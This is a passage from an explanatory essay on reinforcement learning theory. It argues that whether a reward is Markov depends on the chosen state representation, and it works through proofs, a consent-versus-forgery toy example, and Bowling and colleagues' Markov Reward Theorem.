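# When a Reward Is Markov: Dependence on the Choice of State Representation

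## Rewards, histories and states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards, which are numbers that score what happened. Training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. The method suits problems where people can score the outcome but can't specify the right action in advance. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned from 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, according to the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Engineers also use the method to train robots, and to train language models to carry out multi-step tasks.

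Much of the theory assumes that, given the present state, the past adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. This is the Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Informally, a reward is called Markov when the assumption applies to it.

### The loop

A small example in the textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, shows most of the parts. A battery-powered mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue the robot.

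At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a set of sensor readings, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then produces a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and the computation of its reward.

The history is everything the agent has observed and done up to now, in order:

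$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Authors differ on whether past rewards belong in this list. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which language-model agents work, includes them. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out because it assumes that the agent has no access to rewards when it acts. The difference matters because an agent that sees its rewards can sometimes infer things from them that its other observations do not show. Under the definition above, a reward belongs in the history if and only if the agent observes it.

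A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In its most general form it assigns a probability to each action after each possible history. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run, and the usual score is the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth reward from now is multiplied by about 0.39, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. If the rewards are bounded, the return is finite for any $\gamma$ below 1, even if the task never ends.

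The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, which can be very different from always choosing the highest next reward. Recharging earns the can-collecting robot no immediate reward, but it can still be the better choice when the battery is low because it avoids the −3 reward.

### Three things that go by the name of state

The environment state is the full condition of the world, or as much of it as affects what happens next. In the office, this would include the position of every can, the exact charge of the battery and the location of everyone with an unfinished drink. An observation is only the information the agent receives. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent navigating a three-dimensional scene. The full state may include the position and velocity of everything in the scene, while the observation covers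 what is in the agent's field of view.

So the agent generally has no access to the environment state. What it can do, as *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts the standard view, is construct a state of its own as a function of its history. That function is a state representation, written $\phi$:

$$s_t = \phi(h_t)$$

The rule $\phi$ maps each history to a state, and the agent acts on the state. When $\phi$ maps two different histories to the same state, it merges them, and the agent cannot treat them differently. For example, $\phi$ might keep only the latest observation, the last four observations, or a running count of how often each observation has occurred. The can-collecting robot uses a very coarse $\phi$. It bases its decisions on the battery's charge level, so $\phi$ maps every possible history to either "high" or "low".

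From here on "state" without further qualification means the agent's state, the output of $\phi$.

### The Markov property and its two parts

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, gives the Markov property in its usual form:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The left side is the probability of a particular next state and reward given everything that came before, and the right side is the probability of that same state and reward given only the current state and action. The property holds when the two sides are equal in every case. A decision problem with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

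An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a learning algorithm can estimate one value for each state and action and ignore how the agent got there. Nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms assume this, according to Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The equation combines a transition claim, that the probabilities of the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action, and a reward claim, that the expected reward does too. Allen and colleagues write these as separate conditions and require both before they call a process and its state representation Markov. The textbook instead gives one joint probability for the next state and reward, from which one can compute the transition probabilities and the expected rewards separately. Only those two quantities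 matter for the expected return of a policy that acts on the state.

The transition claim can hold while the reward claim fails. The simplest example is a $\phi$ that maps every history to the same state. The next state is then perfectly predictable, and Ni and colleagues point out that this satisfies the transition condition trivially. But such a state is useless for predicting reward in any task where the reward varies with the history.

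*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) gives a less degenerate example. The observations are flips of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and the reward at each step is twice the previous flip plus the current one. If the state is the current flip, the transitions are Markov, because the next flip doesn't depend on earlier ones. But the reward also depends on the previous flip, which this state omits. In state 1, the reward is 3 if the previous flip was 1, and 1 if it was 0. If the state is instead the last two flips, it determines the reward exactly, although the coin and the reward rule are unchanged.

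Merging states can also make transitions depend on history. Allen and colleagues describe a deterministic process with four states. If the agent's representation merges two of them and the agent has been acting at random, one action appears to lead to a particular state half the time. This apparent randomness comes from the merger, and in the case they work through, including what happened one step earlier makes the outcome certain again. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a single merger makes both the transitions and the rewards depend on history.

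A textbook convention makes the reward claim easy to overlook. For agents that see only part of their environment, Sutton and Barto define the Markov property by the next observation alone, so any two histories that $\phi$ merges must give the same probabilities for what the agent observes next. They can leave out the reward because they assume, for convenience, that it is a known function of the observation. Under that assumption, a state that predicts observations also predicts rewards, so the transition claim implies the reward claim. If the reward depends on something the next observation does not reveal, the reward claim must be stated separately.

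### Given states and built states

Textbooks can often speak of "the state" as if it came with the problem. The introduction from 2025 does so openly, treating the agent's input as the full state to keep the exposition simple. Board games make this feel natural. Hutter notes that in chess against an opponent with a fixed way of playing, the current position is enough to play well, without the moves that led to it. The observation is already the state, so there is no need to construct one.

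Even board games are not quite this tidy. The rules of Go forbid certain repetitions, so the legality of a move can depend on earlier positions, and Sutton and Barto say outright that the current board is not a Markov state. AlphaGo Zero's designers dealt with this by giving the network more than the board. Its input had 17 layers: eight for one player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight for the opponent's, and one to show whose turn it was. (Chess has a milder form of the same trouble, since the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved.)

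A robot with a camera has no such starting point. If it is watching a ball, a single sharp image shows where the ball is but not how fast or in which direction it is moving. A ball rolling left and a ball rolling right can produce identical images as they pass the same spot, but the next image will differ between the two cases. The transition claim therefore fails if the state is the latest image. Whether the reward claim also fails depends on the reward. The latest image is enough to determine the reward if the robot earns 1 whenever the ball is in the centre of that image, but not if it earns 1 whenever the ball is rolling towards the goal.

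This case is easy to repair, because position at two successive moments gives velocity. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose own software estimates where the ball is. The designers compute a velocity from consecutive estimates and include it in the 12 numbers that the policy receives. When the robot loses sight of the ball, the position is set to a fixed placeholder and the velocity to zero, so these inputs are the same for a ball that has just shot out of view and one lying still behind the robot.

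Designers of game-playing programs face the same choice. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, took the last four screens as its state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) instead showed the network one screen at a time and gave it an internal memory. The layers that process a single screen cannot detect velocity, yet units in the memory came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) varied how many screens DQN received and how many it skipped between decisions, and found large effects on performance across five games. He concludes that an Atari screen is an observation and that researchers who call it the state are misdescribing the problem, which seems right.

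Language model training has moved from states that are given towards states that must be constructed. In the older style, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), another survey, describes the state as just the prompt. When an agent searches the web, runs code and answers follow-up questions over many steps, its history soon includes tool results, error messages and its own earlier reasoning, and the model may not receive all of it at every step. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training such agents, the model's input is the part of the full state that is visible to it or necessary for its decision. Many agents also keep a memory, which *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as recomputed at each step from the previous memory, the new observation, the last piece of reasoning and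 the feedback from whatever the agent just executed. A designer or a training process has to decide what that memory keeps and discards, and this choice determines $\phi$.

### "This reward is non-Markovian"

Researchers often call a reward Markov or non-Markovian as though this were a property of the reward alone. For example, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the conditions under which "a Markov reward function" can capture a person's preferences. The passage lists the conditions on the preferences carefully but does not specify which state the reward is a function of. This shorthand is harmless as long as writer and reader have the same state in mind.

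A state can leave out history that affects the reward. In the textbook version of the can-collecting robot, a search yields the same number of cans on average whatever the robot did before, so knowing the battery level is enough. In a real office, the yield would fall in rooms the robot had just cleared. An engineer whose robot tracks only its battery would find that the expected reward for searching depends on the past, and would call the reward non-Markovian. A colleague whose robot also recorded when it last visited each room might find no such dependence and call the reward Markov. Both could be right about the same rewards, because their robots use different states.

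*Finite Markov Decision Processes* says that the Markov property is best seen as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". The same applies to rewards: a reward is Markov or non-Markovian only relative to a particular state, so neither claim can be judged until that state is specified. An engineer who hears only that a reward is non-Markovian does not yet know whether to change the reward or the memory.

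## What it means for a reward to be Markov relative to a state representation

A definition of a Markov reward has to mention the representation as well as the reward. Write $R(h,a)$ for the expected reward after history $h$ and action $a$:

$$R(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t+1} \mid h_t = h,\; a_t = a\,]$$

The expectation averages over anything the history and the action do not determine, such as a chance event in the environment. It does not depend on the agent's policy, because the history already includes every action the agent took.

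The reward is Markov relative to $\phi$ if some function $r$ of the state and the action gives the same numbers:

$$R(h,a) = r(\phi(h),a) \quad \text{for every reachable history } h \text{ and available action } a$$

A history is reachable if some sequence of actions could produce it with nonzero probability, even if the agent would never choose those actions. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) use the same condition for agents that see only part of their environment. They call a state that meets this condition "sufficient for performance evaluation" because the state and the action are enough to work out the expected reward.

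An equivalent test does without $r$. The reward is Markov relative to $\phi$ exactly when no two merged histories differ in expected reward for the same action. To see why, suppose first that $r$ exists and that $\phi$ merges $h$ and $h'$. Then

$$R(h,a) = r(\phi(h),a) = r(\phi(h'),a) = R(h',a)$$

so the two histories cannot differ. Conversely, if merged histories never differ, each state has a single expected reward for each action, and $r$ is simply the table of those numbers. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, calls any function that takes the same value on all merged histories $\phi$-uniform.

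Finding two histories that $\phi$ merges but that have different rewards is enough to show that a reward is not Markov relative to $\phi$, but showing that it is Markov requires ruling out every such pair.

### The permission example

Suppose an agent needs an owner's permission, given as a signature on a form, to do some piece of work. In the first step, the agent either asks the owner, for a reward of −0.1, or signs the form itself, for a reward of 0. If asked, the owner agrees and signs with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves the form blank. In the second step, the agent either proceeds with the work or stops, and the run ends. The reward for proceeding is 1 if the owner agreed and −10 if not, and the reward for stopping is 0.

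Only three histories are possible after the first step:

- Granted: the agent asked and the owner signed. Proceeding pays 1.
- Refused: the agent asked and the form stayed blank. Proceeding pays −10.
- Forged: the agent signed the form itself. Proceeding pays −10.

We now compare four representations, each of which also includes the step number. "Form" indicates whether the form has a signature, and "consent" indicates whether the owner has agreed.

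| State (with step number) | Histories merged after the first step | Reward Markov? | Transitions Markov? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | None | Yes | Yes |
| Form and consent | None | Yes | Yes |
| Consent only | Refused and forged | Yes | Yes |
| Form only | Granted and forged | No | Yes |

The first two representations merge no histories, so they pass the test. The consent-only representation merges two histories that differ in what the agent did and in what the form looks like. It also passes, because after both histories the reward is −10 for proceeding and 0 for stopping. The form-only representation merges a history where the reward for proceeding is 1 with one where it is −10, and that one pair is enough to make it fail.

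The transitions are Markov in all four cases. There is only one history at the start, so $\phi$ has nothing to merge it with. With form only, for example, asking leads to a signed form with probability 0.8 and a blank one with probability 0.2, while self-signing always leads to a signed form. After the second action the run ends, whatever the state. (The step number is there for a reason. Without it, form only would merge the blank form at the start with the blank form after a refusal, although the run has two steps left in one case and one in the other.)

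Nothing is hidden from the agent in this example. It can tell from its history whether the owner has agreed, because the owner has agreed if and only if the agent asked and the form came back signed. The Form representation just discards the part of the history that the agent would need to tell.

Proceeding with a signed form no longer has a single expected reward, because the average depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent always asks, the average is 1, and if it always signs the form itself, the average is −10. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, signed forms come from the owner with probability 0.4 and from the agent with probability 0.5, and the average is about −5.1. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* represents this variation as a choice of weights on the merged cases. Each choice gives a different decision process, and when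 the merger has destroyed the Markov property, none of them is faithful to the original. A learning algorithm therefore cannot store one correct value for proceeding with a signed form, however much reward the agent earns.

### Which past the reward may depend on

The definition above is stronger than the usual equation for the Markov property, because it compares the current state with the full history rather than just a list of earlier states and actions. In the permission example, both give the same result for the form-only representation, because the list of earlier actions shows whether the agent asked or signed.

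They can disagree when a representation discards something and no later state or action reveals it. Change the example so that there is no form, the agent can only ask, and the owner answers aloud. Suppose that the agent's state is just the step number. The list of earlier states and actions is then the same after a yes as after a no. Given that list, the expected reward for proceeding is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$$

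in every run, so the usual equation shows no dependence on the past. But the agent heard the answer. Given the full history, the expected reward is 1 after a yes and −10 after a no, and the reward fails the merged-histories test.

The stronger version is better for checking whether a state omits something. The weaker one can detect an omission only if the other states or the agent's actions carry information about the omitted fact, which is less likely the more thoroughly the representation discards that fact.

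### One half without the other

The form-only state has Markov transitions but a non-Markov reward. The rolling ball can have a Markov reward but non-Markov transitions if the state records its position and not its velocity. In an exact version, the ball rolls along a long track with numbered positions, moving one position at each step and never changing direction. The agent's state is the ball's position, and it earns 1 whenever the ball is currently at position 0.

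In one history the ball has just rolled from 2 to 3, and in another it has just rolled from 4 to 3. $\phi$ maps both histories to state 3. The expected reward is 0 in both, and the same reasoning works at every other position, so the reward is Markov. But the next position is 4 in the first history and 2 in the second, so the transitions are not Markov.

This verdict on the reward depends on its timing. Suppose that the agent instead earns 1 when the ball arrives at position 0. From position 1, the next reward is 1 if the ball is rolling left and 0 if it is rolling right, and the reward now fails the test as well. Authors who let the reward function take the next state as an argument, as Allen and colleagues do in their definition, would still count this reward as Markov, because the position the ball reaches determines it completely. When the transitions are Markov, a reward that passes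 in their form also passes in the form used here, since one can average over the next state:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s')$$

When the transitions are not Markov, the two forms may not be equivalent, and here they are not. The version without the next state seems more useful for judging an agent's choices, because the agent has to act before it knows where the ball goes.

Sinha and Mahajan call a state that satisfies both halves an information state, and they present a theorem that the best policy based on an information state does as well as the best policy based on the full history. They also give a convenient way to check the transition half when the representation is updatable, meaning that the current state, the action and the new observation determine the next state. If the current state and action of an updatable representation give the correct probabilities for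 the next observation, they also give the correct probabilities for the next state. The common practice of keeping the last few observations gives an updatable representation, but Sinha and Mahajan point out that it does not in general give an information state.

### Adding detail to a state

One representation is finer than another if it keeps every distinction that the other one makes. In symbols, $\phi_f$ is finer than $\phi_c$ if

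$$\phi_f(h) = \phi_f(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_c(h) = \phi_c(h') \quad \text{for all } h, h'$$

and $\phi_c$ is then the coarser of the two. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition and give the typical case, in which the finer representation uses all the features of the coarser one plus some more. In the permission example, form and consent together are finer than either alone. Neither form only nor consent only is finer than the other, because each merges a pair of histories that the other keeps apart.

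Refining a representation never stops a reward from being Markov. Suppose the reward is Markov relative to $\phi_c$, and $\phi_f$ is finer than $\phi_c$. By the definition of finer, $\phi_c$ merges any two histories that $\phi_f$ merges. Those two histories therefore have the same expected reward for every action, so the reward is also Markov relative to $\phi_f$.

If a reward is not Markov relative to some representation, it is therefore not Markov relative to any coarser one. An engineer whose robot tracks only the form cannot make the reward Markov by tracking less. Adding consent to the state does make it Markov, but not every added detail would. If the engineer adds the colour of the ink instead, and the agent and the owner use the same pen, the state still doesn't distinguish consent the owner granted from consent the agent forged.

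The same argument does not work for transitions, which can stop being Markov when the representation is refined. If every history maps to a single state, the transitions are trivially Markov. Refining this representation to the ball's position makes the reward Markov, since the state now shows whether the ball is at position 0, but the transitions are no longer Markov. Adding the direction of motion makes the transitions Markov again.

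The reward and transition halves differ because the reward does not depend on $\phi$, but the next state does. A finer $\phi$ gives more information for predicting the same reward, but it also makes the next state more detailed, so there is more to predict. Once position is part of the state, for example, the next position has to be predicted from the current state, which the single-state representation did not require.

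So a designer who adds a variable to the state to make the reward Markov should check again that the transitions are Markov, because the new variable may depend on something the state omits. Adding that to the state as well usually fixes the problem.

### Authors who name both sides

The literature on rewards that depend on the past has been careful about this for a long time. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, define a decision process with non-Markovian reward, or NMRDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and Markov transition probabilities, just like an MDP, but its reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far:

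$$R(\langle s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n \rangle)$$

In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. The robot's state records that it has just delivered coffee but not whether anyone asked for it.

"Non-Markovian" here means non-Markovian relative to the set of states in the definition. Bacchus and colleagues note that one could encode such rewards in an ordinary MDP if the states held enough history, and they give an algorithm that constructs these richer states by adding to each old state a label that summarises the relevant past. How long the label has to be depends on the goal. The new process has the same transition probabilities between the old states and gives the same reward for the same sequence of events, but the reward is now a function of the current state.

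They also explain why the reward often isn't Markov even when the effects of actions are. People designing a robot controller can usually find states that make the effects of actions Markov, and this is often the most natural way to describe those effects. But natural rewards often depend on behaviour over time, such as responding to a request or maintaining a safety constraint. A state designed to describe how things move may not include which requests were made and by whom.

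The form-only version of the permission example has the same split but does not quite fit their definition. Their histories list states but not actions, and the states are a blank form and then a signed one, whether the owner or the agent signed it. To cover this case, the reward function would also have to take past actions as input.

Later work kept the definition. Thiebaux (2006), in *NMRDPs*, describes an NMRDP as identical to an MDP except for the domain of the reward function. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, found a practical use for separating the reward from the transitions. Their agent tracks the reward-relevant past with a small automaton, which can be a reward machine, and learns the environment's transitions separately from the automaton's. Because the environment's transitions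 are Markov, what the agent learns about them in one automaton state carries over to all the others. A robot, for example, doesn't have to relearn the layout of an office each time someone orders coffee. On their benchmarks, this approach needed 10 to 100 times less experience than the methods they compared it with, including a standard algorithm that treats each combination of environment state and automaton state as a separate state.

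*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2013) defines the Markov property relative to a state representation. An environment "with a state representation function $\phi$ is Markov" if the resulting states, actions and rewards form an MDP, and many different representations may make the same environment Markov. The paper's problem depends on this definition, because an agent must choose from a finite list of candidate representations, at least one of which is Markov, without knowing which. The algorithm tries each candidate for a while and then keeps using one for as long as the rewards stay high enough. It may never identify a Markov representation, but over time its average reward approaches what it would have received if it had known the best one.

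### Exact, expected and approximate versions

The definition at the start of this section concerns only the expected reward. A stricter, exact version requires merged histories to give the same probability for every possible reward. Suppose that $\phi$ merges two histories, and that proceeding gives a reward of exactly 1 after one of them, and 0 or 2 with equal probability after the other. This reward satisfies the expected version but not the exact one. Hutter uses the exact version and remarks that earlier work constrained only the expectation. The expected version is enough for an agent that maximises expected return. The exact version matters if someone cares about risk. It also matters if the agent observes its rewards and its state records them, because different reward probabilities then lead to different probabilities for the next state.

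Real representations will rarely satisfy either version perfectly. The approximate version allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$:

$$|R(h,a) - r(\phi(h),a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every reachable } h \text{ and available } a$$

The smallest $\varepsilon$ is half the largest difference in reward between histories that the representation merges. For the form-only representation, that difference is 11, between a reward of 1 and one of −10. The best single estimate is the midpoint, −4.5, which is wrong by 5.5 in both cases. If the reward for proceeding without consent were 0.98 instead of −10, the smallest $\varepsilon$ would be 0.01, and one could reasonably call the reward approximately Markov relative to this representation.

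The size of the error has to come with the claim. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), which uses a similar notion for whole models, notes that any model qualifies for a large enough $\varepsilon$. And even small errors can add up over a long task. Jiang and colleagues measure the reward error and the transition error separately and bound how much an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect representation. If the transition error is zero and data is unlimited, their bound on the lost return is

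$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the reward error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible return is 10, and a reward error of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is at most 2. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. Jiang and colleagues also show why a designer might accept some error. A coarser representation has fewer states, so the agent sees each one more often and needs less data to estimate its rewards and transitions.

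Hutter proves that an agent can find a near-optimal policy even if neither half of the Markov property holds, as long as merged histories have nearly the same optimal value for each action. This value counts all future rewards, not just the next one. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$. After one history, an action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later. After another, the same action gives 0 immediately and 2 a step later. The expected next rewards differ, but both returns are 1. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a value for each state and action, still converges under a condition of this kind. Form only does not meet such a condition, because the run ends after the agent proceeds, so the values are the rewards themselves, 1 and −10.

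Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, judge a state representation only by the agent's performance, with no requirement on rewards or values. Language-model agents usually receive their full history at every step. Chittepu and colleagues searched for short programs that update a compact state to replace that history, and accepted a program if a fixed agent succeeded about as often with the compact state as with the full history. In simulated household and science tasks, the programs cut the agent's average input by up to 71% and 57% respectively, with no detectable loss of success.

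A representation can pass this performance test even if the reward is not Markov relative to it. For example, an agent that always asks for consent and proceeds only with a signed form does exactly as well with the form-only state as with its full history, because in its own runs a signature always means consent. But the agent could still sign the form itself, so the forged history is reachable and the reward is not Markov. Allen and colleagues raise a related concern that measures of similarity between states can be too weak if they assume a particular policy, because the policy changes during learning. If further training leads this agent to try signing forms itself, a signature will no longer guarantee consent, and the agent will not be able to tell real consent from forgery using the form-only state.

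## Why every reward is Markov in the full history, and what that leaves unsolved

Refining a representation never stops a reward from being Markov, so a designer who wants to be sure the reward is Markov can use the finest representation, the agent's full history. Every reward is Markov relative to the full history, and the proof is short.

### The proof

Let $\phi$ be the identity, so that the state is the history itself:

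$$\phi(h) = h$$

The identity merges no histories, so every reward passes the merged-histories test. The function $r$ in the definition is simply $R$.

The argument assumes only that the reward has an expected value after every history and action, so the reward can depend on something that happened thousands of steps ago or on the order of events. The transitions are also Markov, because the next state is the current history with the latest action and observation added, and its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Any decision problem therefore becomes an MDP if the designer takes the full history as the state.

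Hutter noted in 2008 that the identity map, which uses the full history as the state, is always sufficient but not very useful, because the environment as a function of whole histories is hard or impossible to learn.

### From a goal to a reward

The proof starts with a reward, but people more often start with a goal, which is a view about which courses of events are better than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines how to get from a goal to a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal.

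Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a preference between histories. Since chance often affects what happens, the preference also covers lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. A history is a sequence of transitions, and each transition is an observation together with the action that follows it. They write a transition as $t$, which here does not mean a time step. If the preference meets four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each history, and the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility.

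The reward for a transition is then the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Over a run of $n$ transitions, starting from the empty history $h_0$, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[u(h_i) - u(h_{i-1})\big] = u(h_n) - u(h_0)$$

Every utility between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the last utility minus the first. Since $u(h_0)$ is the same for every run, a policy with a higher expected total reward also has a higher expected utility.

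In the permission example, suppose the utility is −0.1 once the agent has asked, and 0.9 once it has asked, received a signature and proceeded. The two rewards are −0.1 and 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1, as before. If the agent forges the signature and proceeds, the utilities are 0 and then −10, and the rewards are also 0 and −10. An owner who cares only about how a run ends could instead give every unfinished history a utility of 0. The total for each finished run would be the same, but the agent would receive all of it at the last step.

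The sum above has no discount factor. If the agent discounts by a constant $\gamma$, the designer can cancel the discount by dividing the $i$-th reward by $\gamma^{i-1}$. The full history includes the step number, so the rescaled reward is still a function of the history. However, the rescaled rewards soon become awkwardly large. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the hundredth reward has to be about 34,000 times larger than it would be without discounting.

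Runs that never end have no last history to evaluate, so they need a further convention. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if, from some step onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always preferred to the other's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural reading but only one of several. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, assign utilities to endless histories directly. They extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward in a very wide range of environments, to these utilities and prove that a best policy exists if the utility is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.

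Some such condition is necessary for a best policy to exist. Suppose an agent may press a button once, for a utility of $1 - 1/n$ if it does so at step $n$ and 0 if it never does. Pressing later is always better, but never pressing gives 0, the same as pressing at step 1. No policy is best, even though the reward is well defined on histories and Markov relative to the full history.

### Rewards on the latest transition

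Computing the telescoped reward requires the full history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or outside observer with limited memory may be unable to do this, so they ask when a goal can be expressed with a reward $r(t)$ that depends only on the latest transition $t$. The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may also depend on that transition, which lets one formula cover several kinds of task. A constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a constant of 1 gives an undiscounted sum, and a factor of 0 on a transition marks the end of an episode.

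Their Markov Reward Theorem states that such an $r$ and $\gamma$ exist if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four are the conditions for a utility function, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
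- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting a transition $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by $\gamma(t)$.

The first four are enough for the telescoping construction. Some goals, such as maximising one average reward while keeping another above a limit, violate even these four, and no reward on histories represents them.

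Bowling and colleagues state the fifth axiom without mentioning utilities, as indifference (∼) between two lotteries. With $w = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$, the axiom is

$$w\,(t \cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t \cdot B) + (1-w)\,A$$

When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both sides give even odds of the two histories, and the axiom requires that it not matter which of them has the extra transition in front. To derive the reward, let $A$ be some history $h$ and $B$ the empty history, with utility 0. Taking utilities of both sides and multiplying by $\gamma(t)+1$ gives

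$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \quad \text{where } r(t) = u(t)$$

Applying this again to the rest of the history, and then to the rest of that, gives a discounted sum:

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3 \ldots) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \cdots$$

Each reward in the sum depends only on its own transition. The telescoping construction measures the value of a transition added to the end of a history, given everything before it. Under the new axiom, a transition added to the beginning can shrink the difference in value between two futures but can't reverse their order.

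The permission example breaks this rule if the agent observes only the form and the step number. Compare two futures that begin with the agent seeing a signed form, one in which it proceeds and one in which it stops. If the transition that comes before both futures is asking the owner, proceeding is better by 1. If that transition is forging the signature, proceeding is worse by 10. Multiplying the original difference between the futures by factors between 0 and 1 can't produce both results, because one is positive and the other negative. If each observation also showed whether the owner had agreed, the two signed forms would be different observations, and the example's rewards would satisfy the axiom with $\gamma(t) = 1$. The theorem therefore also depends on a representation, because its state is the latest observation, and what that observation includes can determine whether the same goal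 satisfies the axiom.

The theorem concerns whether a goal has any suitable reward, not whether a particular reward is Markov. Suppose the utility of a history is a discounted sum with a constant $\gamma$. The telescoping construction then gives a reward of $\gamma^{i-1} r(t_i)$ at step $i$, which is not Markov relative to the latest observation unless the observation shows the step number. But $r(t)$, summed with discount $\gamma$, expresses the same goal and is Markov. An engineer who finds that a reward depends on the past should check for an equivalent Markov reward before adding memory.

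When the axioms hold, an algorithm by Bowling and colleagues can work out the reward and the discount from comparisons between very short histories. With 10 observations and 4 actions there are 40 transitions, and the algorithm compares only 81 histories: the empty history, each transition once, and each transition twice in a row. A transition $t$ twice in a row is worth $r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$, which determines the discount $\gamma(t)$ unless $r(t)$ is 0.

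### States that never recur

With the full history as the state, the same small problem has

$$(10 \times 4)^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{32}$$

possible histories of 20 steps. An agent that visited a billion of them every second would need more than $10^{15}$ years to see each one once. If the state were the last four observations, there would be 10,000 states.

The size is only part of the trouble. Q-learning corrects its estimates for a state whenever the agent returns to that state. An agent never returns to a history, because every step makes the history longer. Hutter shows where this affects the mathematics. The optimal value of an action after history $h$ satisfies

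$$Q^*(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h',a') \mid h,a\,\big]$$

where $h'$ is $h$ with the action and the next observation added. In an MDP with a few hundred states, the state on the right is one of the same few hundred, so there are as many equations as unknowns and one can solve them. With histories, the right side always refers to a longer history than the left. The equation is still true, but Hutter points out that it rules out any learning method based on counting visits.

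If the run restarts, histories can repeat across runs. The permission example has only three histories after its first step, so an agent could learn the value of each from a few dozen tries. Learning a separate value for each history becomes impractical even when runs are fairly short.

Wyeth and Hutter choose to work with whole histories, but they acknowledge that without the Markov property or something like it, it is difficult to prove that an agent will converge on good behaviour. They can prove that the best policy exists, which is much weaker than showing how to find it.

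An agent can still receive its full history as input, as many language-model agents do. But an agent that learned about each history separately would learn almost nothing. To apply what it learns from one history to the next, it has to treat some histories alike, which again raises the question of which differences matter to the reward.

### A claim that excludes nothing

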